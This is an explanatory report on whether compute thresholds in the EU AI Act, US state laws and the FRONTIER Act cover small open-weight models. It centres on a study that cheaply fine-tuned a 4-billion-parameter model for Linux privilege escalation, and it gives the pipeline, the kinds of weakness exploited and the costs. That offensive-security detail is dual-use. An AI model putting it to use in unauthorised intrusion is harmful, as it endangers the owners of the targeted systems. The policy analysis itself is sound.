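# Can AI Thresholds Hold When Small Models Learn Dangerous Skills in Generated Environments?

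## What thresholds are meant to do, and why small models test them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model or to the company that trains it. Governments have used them since 2023 to pick out the models that deserve official attention. California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

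In 2026, researchers at TU Wien in Vienna took a freely downloadable model with 4 billion parameters and trained it further to get from an ordinary user account on a Linux computer to full control of the machine, a task in offensive security. The final training runs cost about $121 in rented computing time, excluding data collection, tuning and testing. These runs were several hundred thousand times too small to reach California's threshold. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's success rate on the researchers' test rose from 40.8% to 93.3%, compared with 100% for Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model that runs only on hosted servers.

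### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed pattern. To produce a reply, a computer combines the user's text with those numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, a program sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it.

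Training computation, or "compute", is the total number of operations performed during that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Compute doesn't measure how fast the operations are performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

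By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, processed. A 4-billion-parameter model would need to process about 4,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, but the largest published training sets contain tens of trillions. Small models, those that run on one consumer graphics card (at present up to roughly 40 billion parameters), are therefore almost certain to fall below the threshold because of their size.

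Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model acquires broad knowledge from an enormous and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. If a stronger model wrote the examples, this is called distillation, and the stronger model is the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The reward is called "verifiable" if an automatic check, rather than a human grader, decides whether the task was done. The Vienna group used supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the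 same report, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger pretraining runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

Developers then choose how to release their model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send requests to it over the internet. An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify, including through further post-training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights that are already public.

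### Three kinds of control

Discussions of AI policy often run together three controls that depend on different facts and bind different people.

| Control | What it depends on | When it acts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Number of operations in training | From the planning of a training run | The developer that trains the model |
| Capability threshold | Tests for a dangerous level of skill | Once there is a model to test, usually before release | The developer, under a law or its own safety framework |
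| Access control | Who the user is and what the user does | At every use, while the developer hosts the model | Users and customers |

Regulators ultimately care about risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Some industries limit risk directly. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this approach. They recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds, because a model's skills are easier to test than its eventual effects. Skill is still an imperfect guide to risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well defended their targets are. The computation used to train a model is a less direct measure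 of risk, because it is only a rough guide to skill. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended using it only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, after which capability tests determine what safeguards they need.

If closer examination is compulsory only for models above a cutoff, a smaller model may never undergo one. California's law, for example, requires large developers to define and assess capability thresholds, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company can still test its smaller models voluntarily.

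Access controls have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer that hosts its model can refuse a customer, watch for abuse, or withdraw a faulty version, but it can't do any of these with a copy that someone has downloaded. Tse and colleagues searched an existing risk-management framework for measures that assume this kind of control.

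### Why regulators count operations

The first argument for basing thresholds on training computation is that developers can estimate it before training begins, while a capability test needs at least a partly trained model. Developers have to make this estimate because they are about to commit large sums to hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator can therefore attach duties to the training run itself, such as protecting the weights from theft during training.

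Computation also tracked general capability reasonably well. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the amount of computation used in training and a model's error in predicting text. Lower error tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. Estimating risk this way requires inferring prediction error from computation, capability from error, and risk from capability, and Heim and Koessler concede that all three relationships are loose. They call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they would not use it to determine what safeguards a model needs.

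Training computation is a crude measure, but it is hard to game. A developer could train a model to score badly on a particular test while keeping most of its abilities, but using less computation with the same methods would produce a weaker model. A cloud company can also confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

Large training runs are also expensive. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the computation for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and earlier experiments. Few organisations could pay that, so a high threshold exempted universities and start-ups. California's legislators stated this aim in the law's opening findings, and a statement in the Legislature's analysis of the bill described the covered companies as spending hundreds of millions of dollars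 on training.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows as chips get cheaper and budgets rise. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above an estimated 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. This growth makes a threshold more expensive to administer, but regulators can respond by raising it. Raising it does not help with small models that fall below the threshold but may still be dangerous. California's legislators also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

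A count of training operations also leaves out anything that happens after training. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that users can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or adding software that gives it tools and memory. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first screening, but insufficient as a system of governance.

### The two conditions a training threshold needs

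In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and any model that someone can train below the threshold must not be dangerous.

Barnett envisions a much stricter system than any law now in force, with an international ban on training above a set amount of compute and inspectors monitoring all large clusters. If either condition fails in that system, a prohibited kind of model can be built. Under a law that requires only reports and tests, the failure is milder, because it means nobody has a legal duty to examine the model.

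The first condition assumes that training a model takes far more hardware than using it. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running it takes only a few, so training is far easier to detect and restrain. Post-training a small model can take far less hardware than frontier training. The Vienna runs used four data-centre chips for about 13 hours, which monitoring of large clusters would not detect. They were possible because another organisation had already paid for the pretraining and published the resulting model.

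The second condition can fail in two ways, which call for different responses.

One is that researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a given level of general ability takes less computation each year. This improves every skill more or less together. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold, which makes any forecast of when a given capability will fall below the threshold doubtful. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, though it would then cover more and smaller developers. Heim and Koessler expected the change to be gradual enough to allow for such adjustments, but they cannot continue indefinitely. Barnett writes that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible.

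The other way is for someone to add one narrow skill to an existing model. The model's general ability need not improve, and the total amount of computation hardly changes. Even if the Vienna group's chips had run at their full theoretical speed throughout, the two training stages would have used roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, about 1/500,000 of California's threshold. A threshold low enough to catch that run would also catch an immense number of harmless ones.

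Whether a law counts post-training computation makes little difference for a small model, because the model's total stays far below the threshold either way. California's law counts it. Heim and Koessler advised against doing so, partly because post-training usually took about 1% as much computation as pretraining and partly because so many outside developers repeat it on the same model. But according to estimates they cite, post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. They accepted that some low-compute models could present significant risks.

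Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any system that somebody could modify to cause catastrophic harm, which makes narrow specialisation matter more than it might seem to. Under this definition, an innocuous small model breaks the second condition once cheap post-training could make it dangerous.

The Vienna model is a long way from that. Taking over a machine where the attacker already has an account is one stage of an attack, and every test machine had a known kind of weakness. The specialist succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on the one kind the researchers deliberately kept out of its training. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that also fits on a consumer graphics card, succeeded in all 10 without special training, although it did worse than the specialist across the whole test. Normann and colleagues think this suggests that the missing skill depends heavily on knowledge from pretraining.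 If they are right, the two processes reinforce each other, because cheaper general capability gives anyone who wants a specialist a better model to start from.

### Small models and large open-weight models

Many open-weight models are large, so being able to obtain one doesn't mean having the hardware to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. The Vienna specialist takes up 8 gigabytes and fits easily on a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

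The two groups therefore fall outside different controls. A very large open-weight model may well exceed a compute threshold, which gives its developer legal duties before release, but access controls no longer work once the weights are public. Neither control applies to a small open-weight model. Large open-weight models also help make small ones capable. The Vienna group used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model of about 160 gigabytes, as its teacher, so stricter limits on who may use closed models would not have prevented the training.

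## How current rules decide which models they cover

The European Union and several American states have adopted rules that identify advanced AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, and a bill before the US Congress would do the same nationally. None of them counts the computation a model performs when people use it, a gap that Ansari also found in an earlier American executive order and in the UK's voluntary code. The rules differ mainly in what they count as training computation and in how they treat someone who modifies another developer's model.

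### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who releases a general-purpose AI model in the EU and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these parts of the Act. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

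A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, which means many small models qualify. Computation depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so one of the Commission's worked examples exceeds the threshold with 600 million parameters, while another with 3.8 billion falls below it because its developer used about one-eleventh as much text. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but these duties don't include testing the model for dangerous skills. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence needn't provide the documentation.

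Under the EU AI Act, testing becomes compulsory when a model is classified as posing systemic risk. A model is classified this way if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers count the operations themselves, and the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. A developer that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. One that expects to stay below it must keep checking, because any post-training it does later adds to the total. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

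This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the largest small models come close to it. The biggest training set in the Commission's examples has 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 40-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text would take less than a tenth of the threshold.

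A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the duties apply while the European Commission decides. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, and a model that needs them still poses that risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer.

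The standard of comparison rises as the most advanced models improve. That suits a law aimed at those models, but small models usually acquire a skill after larger ones have advanced beyond it. A small model could match the hacking ability of last year's systemic-risk models and still fall well short of this year's, even though it could do the same damage to a badly protected computer.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of business users in the EU. The heavier duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

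The EU could require systemic-risk testing of a dangerous small model only by designating it, and the criteria for designation are poorly suited to specialized models. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and excelling at one task may not be enough. The model must also be general-purpose, and the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, however much computation went into them. A fine-tuned language model often keeps enough general ability to qualify as general-purpose. But the Commission would first have to find out about the model, and nobody has to notify it of a model this small.

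The duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

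The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year but left work on the criteria for systemic risk until later. In September 2026, Ansari still gave 10^25 as the threshold in force.

### What goes into the EU total

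The total for a distilled model depends on whether its teacher's computation counts. For the 10^25 test, the European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by a model), unless the data are public. Developers also have to count the computation for discarded examples, so one that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100.

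The compute used to train a teacher model doesn't count toward the total for a small model distilled from it. If the teacher took 10^26 operations to train, the developer leaves those out and adds only the compute the teacher used to write the examples. Two small models can therefore have the same total even though one learned from a far more capable model. Counting the teacher's training would cause the opposite problem, since every model distilled from a frontier model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, however weak it was.

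Developers can also leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. But if they start from existing weights, they must include the computation that went into those weights.

Below the systemic-risk level, the Commission uses a narrower count, which includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. This also excludes the computation the teacher uses to write examples. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of its computation goes into attempting tasks and the rest into adjusting the model's weights, and the guidelines give no example of it. The same count also determines whether someone who modifies a small model becomes legally responsible for the result.

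### Modifying another developer's model

If the original developer trains its model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. If someone else trains it further, they may become the model's "provider", the Act's term for whoever bears the legal duties. In the Commission's view, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

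The European Commission's working test for a significant change to a model is whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original training. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a legal threshold instead, which is 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model carries systemic risk and 10^23 if it doesn't. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications currently reach that level and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high one-third threshold as a way of letting most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden.

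Computation is a poor measure of change when the training is narrow. The Vienna researchers more than doubled their model's success rate on a hacking test using less than 1% of even the lower fallback amount of computation. Most people would call that a significant change in capability. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still argue that the maker of such a specialized model is a provider. But it would have to argue against its own published test, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law.

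Even if the modifier did become a provider, the duties would cover only the modification, for example documenting the changes and summarizing the new training data. The modified model is presumed to carry systemic risk only if the original did. A person could therefore use more than a third of a small model's original training computation to teach it to attack computers, and the EU would require some paperwork but no test of what the model had learned. The Commission could require a test only after designating it as a model with systemic risk.

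### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal compute threshold in force. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release.

Three states have gone further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. "Large" developers, which the laws define by revenue, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's revenue threshold is $500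 million a year. Illinois would also require independent audits of large developers.

| Instrument | Status | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
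| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order |

SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum made its comparison. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office later listed SB 315 as a state statute, alongside the California and New York laws.

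### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no progress beyond referral to committee as of September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or a teacher model's computation.

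Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, whatever the developer's revenue. An earlier draft had exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which could have left out a rich start-up with nothing to sell. Heavier duties depend on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years:

- Above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in spending, a developer would also have to register with the government, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
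- Above $5 billion in revenue and from $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate. This organisation would report at least every six months.

These financial tests apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company with high revenue would have no obligations under the bill for a model below 10^26 operations. The sponsors intended a narrow scope. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin describes the bill as focusing only on a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

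The bill would also make the threshold hard to adapt to small models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted, but would have no power to lower them. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that capture the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do. By contrast, the EU's Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold and add other indicators.

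The Commerce Secretary would gain an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power, too, applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a small model.

### How public availability affects the definition of risk

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model can do so by helping someone develop or release a cyber weapon, but this counts only if the assistance "is not publicly available".

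This wording could weaken frontier developers' duties as open-weight models improve. If anyone can download a small model that gives the same help, a frontier developer could argue that the help is now publicly available and that its own model adds no catastrophic risk. This argument has some logic because restricting one source does little good when others are freely available. But accepting it would also mean that developers' legal duty to look for a dangerous skill shrank as the skill spread.

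Another clause in the definition limits this argument by excluding information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer couldn't use this exclusion by showing that another foundation model provides the same information. But the clause covers only information, and an AI agent that carries out part of an attack provides more than that. A model specialized for hacking may also fall outside the bill's definition of a foundation model, because its maker didn't design it for general use. Its output could then count as a public source. The bill leaves these questions to regulators and courts.

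The public-availability condition doesn't apply when a frontier model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, so that risk counts even if other models could do the same. Releasing a frontier model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment and public report. But harm from a small open-weight model falls outside the definition, because the risk has to come from a frontier model.

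### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Companies' own capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, so in principle they apply to models of any size. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

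To check whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and then do more detailed investigations, which can include work by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

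This process takes far more judgement than counting operations. Staff must choose the tests, give the model suitable tools and enough attempts, and decide whether success in a simulated network would carry over to a real one. If they test too little, they may underestimate the model. The Vienna specialist, which performs only one stage of an attack, would probably fall well short of "High".

OpenAI's framework is a commitment about its own models and does not bind competitors or outsiders who train an open-weight model. Laws can make such commitments enforceable, but only against the company that made them. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and an outside auditor would check that they did. The government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but each company would identify its own risk thresholds, so two companies could set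 different thresholds for dangerous cyber skill and both comply. The framework would have to cover a company's frontier models but not its small ones, so testing the small ones would remain voluntary.

### A fine-tuned small model under each regime

Suppose a security company downloads an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, trains it on generated hacking tasks with about as much computation as the Vienna group used, and publishes the new weights.

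| Regime | Original developer's duties for this model | Fine-tuner's duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and a summary of training data, if the model is general-purpose and has a free and open-source licence | None, under the one-third test |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | None | None |
| Company safety frameworks | Whatever its own framework promises | None, unless it has adopted one |

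In the EU, the answer could change only if the Commission departed from its one-third test or designated the model. Even after designation, the duties would be hard to apply because they fall on the provider. Under the one-third test, the fine-tuner isn't the provider of the modified model, and the original developer had no part in making it dangerous. A fine-tuner that kept the model for private use would normally not have placed a model on the EU market.

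In the United States, these results are the same whether the original developer is a start-up or one of the largest AI companies. A company that also trains frontier models has duties for those models, but its small open-weight models fall below the threshold.

The answer is less clear if the security company starts from an open-weight model whose original training took more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run as well as later fine-tuning, so the modified model might qualify as a frontier model after very little extra training. But the bill seems to define a developer as an organisation that itself used the required computation. If courts read it that way, the fine-tuner would still have no duties.

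The original model's licence may limit how the model is used. The European Commission accepts that a free and open-source licence can include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety. A developer could sue someone who broke these terms, if it could identify them, but a lawsuit would not remove copies already in circulation.

Criminal law applies whatever the size of the model. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits breaking into computers without authorisation and intentionally damaging them, as well as attempting or conspiring to do so. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish similar conduct, along with making or distributing a program designed mainly for such attacks, if the person intends it to be used for one. Prosecutors would have to show that model weights count as such a program and prove the intent, which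 would be difficult if a company had trained the model for authorised security testing. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but generally applicable laws would remain, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

A security company that trains its model on its own test machines and publishes it for defenders would therefore normally commit no crime. Someone who downloads the model and uses it to break into a hospital's network would be committing a crime, but the police would have to identify that person, usually after the attack.

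## How generated environments turn a small general model into a specialist

A company that wants to train a model for authorised security testing needs a great many machines that the model may attack. Generated environments supply these. Each one is a practice task, produced by a program or another model, with a simulated or real computer system to act on. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that real systems are expensive and risky to practise on and hard to return to the same starting state. Hand-built simulations avoid those problems but take a lot of work and cover few situations.

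The training usually has four stages. First, a program generates many varied tasks. Second, a teacher model attempts them, and the researchers record its successful attempts. Third, the small model learns to imitate those records. Fourth, it practises on its own with a verifiable reward. Normann and colleagues, the Vienna group, used all four stages and measured the model before training, after imitation and after practice.

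### Generating the practice machines

Taking over a Linux machine from an ordinary user account is called privilege escalation. To do this, the model has to reach the administrator account, "root". It works in rounds. In each round, it reads the results so far, reasons about them and issues one or more commands, and a program runs the commands and returns the output.

The researchers wrote ten generators, each of which plants one publicly documented kind of weakness in a fresh Linux system, such as a reusable password left in a file or a scheduled job that ordinary users can alter. Each generator picks usernames, passwords, file locations and similar details at random, so memorising one machine helps little with the next. It also produces a reference solution, which the researchers used to check automatically that the weakness could be exploited.

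Each attempt runs in a new copy of the machine, and each copy contains a random secret in a file that only root can read. The attempt counts as a success only if the program can verify root access by reading that secret, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming to have taken over the machine.

### Imitating a teacher

The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved these practice machines often enough that recording its attempts at scale was practical. The researchers kept only successful attempts, 2,000 in total, with the same number from each generator. The small model, Qwen3 4B, then learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and commands.

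In some recordings, the researchers gave the teacher the hidden solution. This made its attempts shorter and more often successful, but the small model learned less from them. When the records included the teacher's full reasoning, the small model succeeded on 65.2% of new practice machines after studying a teacher with the solution and on 73.2% after studying one without it. A teacher that already knows the answer does not need to search or recover from dead ends, so its records contain few examples of either. They may also include steps that the small model cannot infer from what it can see.

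Removing the reasoning from the second kind of record, leaving only the commands, cut success from 73.2% to 56.4%. The small model apparently benefited from seeing why the teacher chose each command.

### Practising with a verifiable reward

Imitation prepares a model only for situations the teacher encountered. The small model makes different mistakes, and may then face output unlike anything in the records. Practice lets it learn from the situations its own choices create.

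The basic reward depends only on the final result:

- +1 if the check confirms root access
- −1 if it doesn't

The training program has the model attempt the same machine eight times and compares each reward with the average of the eight. Suppose two attempts succeed and six fail. The average is −0.5, so each success scores 1.5 above it and each failure 0.5 below it. The program then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to identify the decisive command. Over many machines, useful choices appear more often in successes than in failures, so the model gradually becomes more likely to make them.

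The version the researchers finally chose adds a bonus of at most 0.1 for successes that take less computing time, and a smaller penalty for commands the program can't run. Both are small enough that any success scores higher than any failure.

### Why imitation comes first

If all eight attempts fail, each scores −1, which is also the average, so the comparison doesn't favor any choice over another. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time, so most of the computation used for practice teaches it nothing about how to succeed. Imitation raises the success rate enough that practice can start to work.

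Qu (2026) isolated this effect in *Primitives and Paths*, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to apply two simple operations to a string of five digits, several times and in a given order. After some initial training, all three could carry out each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 combined test problems in 64 attempts at each. Two of the models still scored zero after practising with a pass-or-fail reward. The third, which had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems beforehand with 64 attempts at each, improved to 47.6%.

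One of the two models that had been stuck at zero reached 19.2% after studying 300 worked examples of combined problems, and practice then raised it to 86.8%. Learning the separate steps had not been enough, because the model earned a reward only when it put them all together.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this limit depends on the kind of reward. One model solved a competition maths problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to only 10.2%, but a reward that also gave credit for correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The researchers had built that reward for this one problem, whose solution they knew. Normann and colleagues also considered rewarding partial progress, but had no reliable way to check it across different kinds of weakness.

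Before any special training, the Vienna model already succeeded in 40.8% of attempts on the final test, so practice alone would probably have taught it something. The experiments compare different kinds of imitation and different rewards, but they don't compare practice with and without imitation, so they can't show how much worse the model would have been without it. Despite the 40.8% average, there may also be kinds of weakness that the model almost never exploits, and imitation would matter most for those.

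### Keeping the test out of the training

A model may score high on a security test because it has learned a skill or because it has seen the answers. To tell which, Normann and colleagues kept three sets of machines separate.

The model trained on the first set. The second set came from the same ten generators but used different passwords, filenames and vulnerable programs. For one kind of weakness, the training machines used 24 programs and the second set used three others. The researchers used this second set for every development decision, including which reward to use and when to stop training. The third set was an existing test of 12 fixed scenarios, which they did not use until the end. They had removed its passwords, file locations and other specific values from the generators in advance, and a scan of every recorded attempt found no traces of them.

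The second set matters because researchers can overfit to a test without training on it. If they had tried dozens of versions of the model on the 12 scenarios and kept the best, its score would have been partly due to luck.

These precautions rule out memorised answers, but the test still closely resembles the training. Ten of the 12 scenarios use kinds of weakness the model had practised on, with new details. The eleventh grants unrestricted administrator rights without a password. No generator produced quite that situation, but the untrained model could already solve it. The researchers deliberately kept the twelfth kind of weakness out of the training. The test therefore provides good evidence of how well the model handles new examples of familiar weaknesses, but very little about how it handles unfamiliar ones.

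### Results

Each model attempted each scenario 10 times, for 120 attempts in all. The main measure is the share of attempts that reached root within 20 rounds.

| Model | Runs on the consumer graphics card used in the study | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | Yes | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, after imitation | Yes | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, after imitation and practice | Yes | 93.3% |
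| Qwen3 14B, no special training | Yes | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no special training | Yes | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | No | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 100% |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. After imitation alone, the model solved two familiar scenarios only half the time, and it tended to run out of rounds on both. One involved a weak administrator password, and the other a scheduled job that takes several steps to exploit. After practice, the model solved each 10 times out of 10.

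With a limit of five rounds, the specialist scored 78.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.7%. The specialist has practised on these kinds of weakness, so it can check the likely places first, while a general model may spend its first few rounds exploring. This makes the specialist faster at finding weaknesses of the kinds it has practised on, but Claude solved every scenario when it had 20 rounds.

In earlier work, a professional penetration tester with seven years' experience succeeded in about 75% of the same 12 scenarios, taking roughly five minutes on each. The tester worked under different limits and could use the internet, so this figure gives only a rough idea of the difficulty.

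Training also made the model less dependent on careful instructions, so a user needs less skill to direct it. In a separate set of attempts, the researchers replaced their detailed instructions with a bare statement of the task. The untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while the specialist's went from 90.0% to 88.3%.

The two final training runs cost $121.08, about $15 for imitation and $106 for practice. The earlier experiments cost more, because the researchers trained with each of four rewards for more than three times as long as the final model needed. At the same rate, that would have cost about $1,400. Anyone repeating the work could skip much of this experimentation, because the group published its findings, code, data and models.

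The specialist is also cheap to use. Normann and colleagues estimate that it costs $0.00213 per successful takeover, including failed attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 costs $0.1759, about 83 times as much. Compared with using Claude, the savings would cover the $121 training cost after roughly 700 successes. Compared with using the teacher, which cost $0.00469 per success, only 2.2 times as much as the specialist, that would take about 47,000 successes. For most users, the savings would matter less than being able to run the model on their own hardware, which lets defenders avoid sending details of their systems to another company.

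### The weakness missing from training

All eight of the specialist's failures came from the one withheld scenario, which it solved in 2 of 10 attempts. Giving it 60 rounds instead of 20 added only one success.

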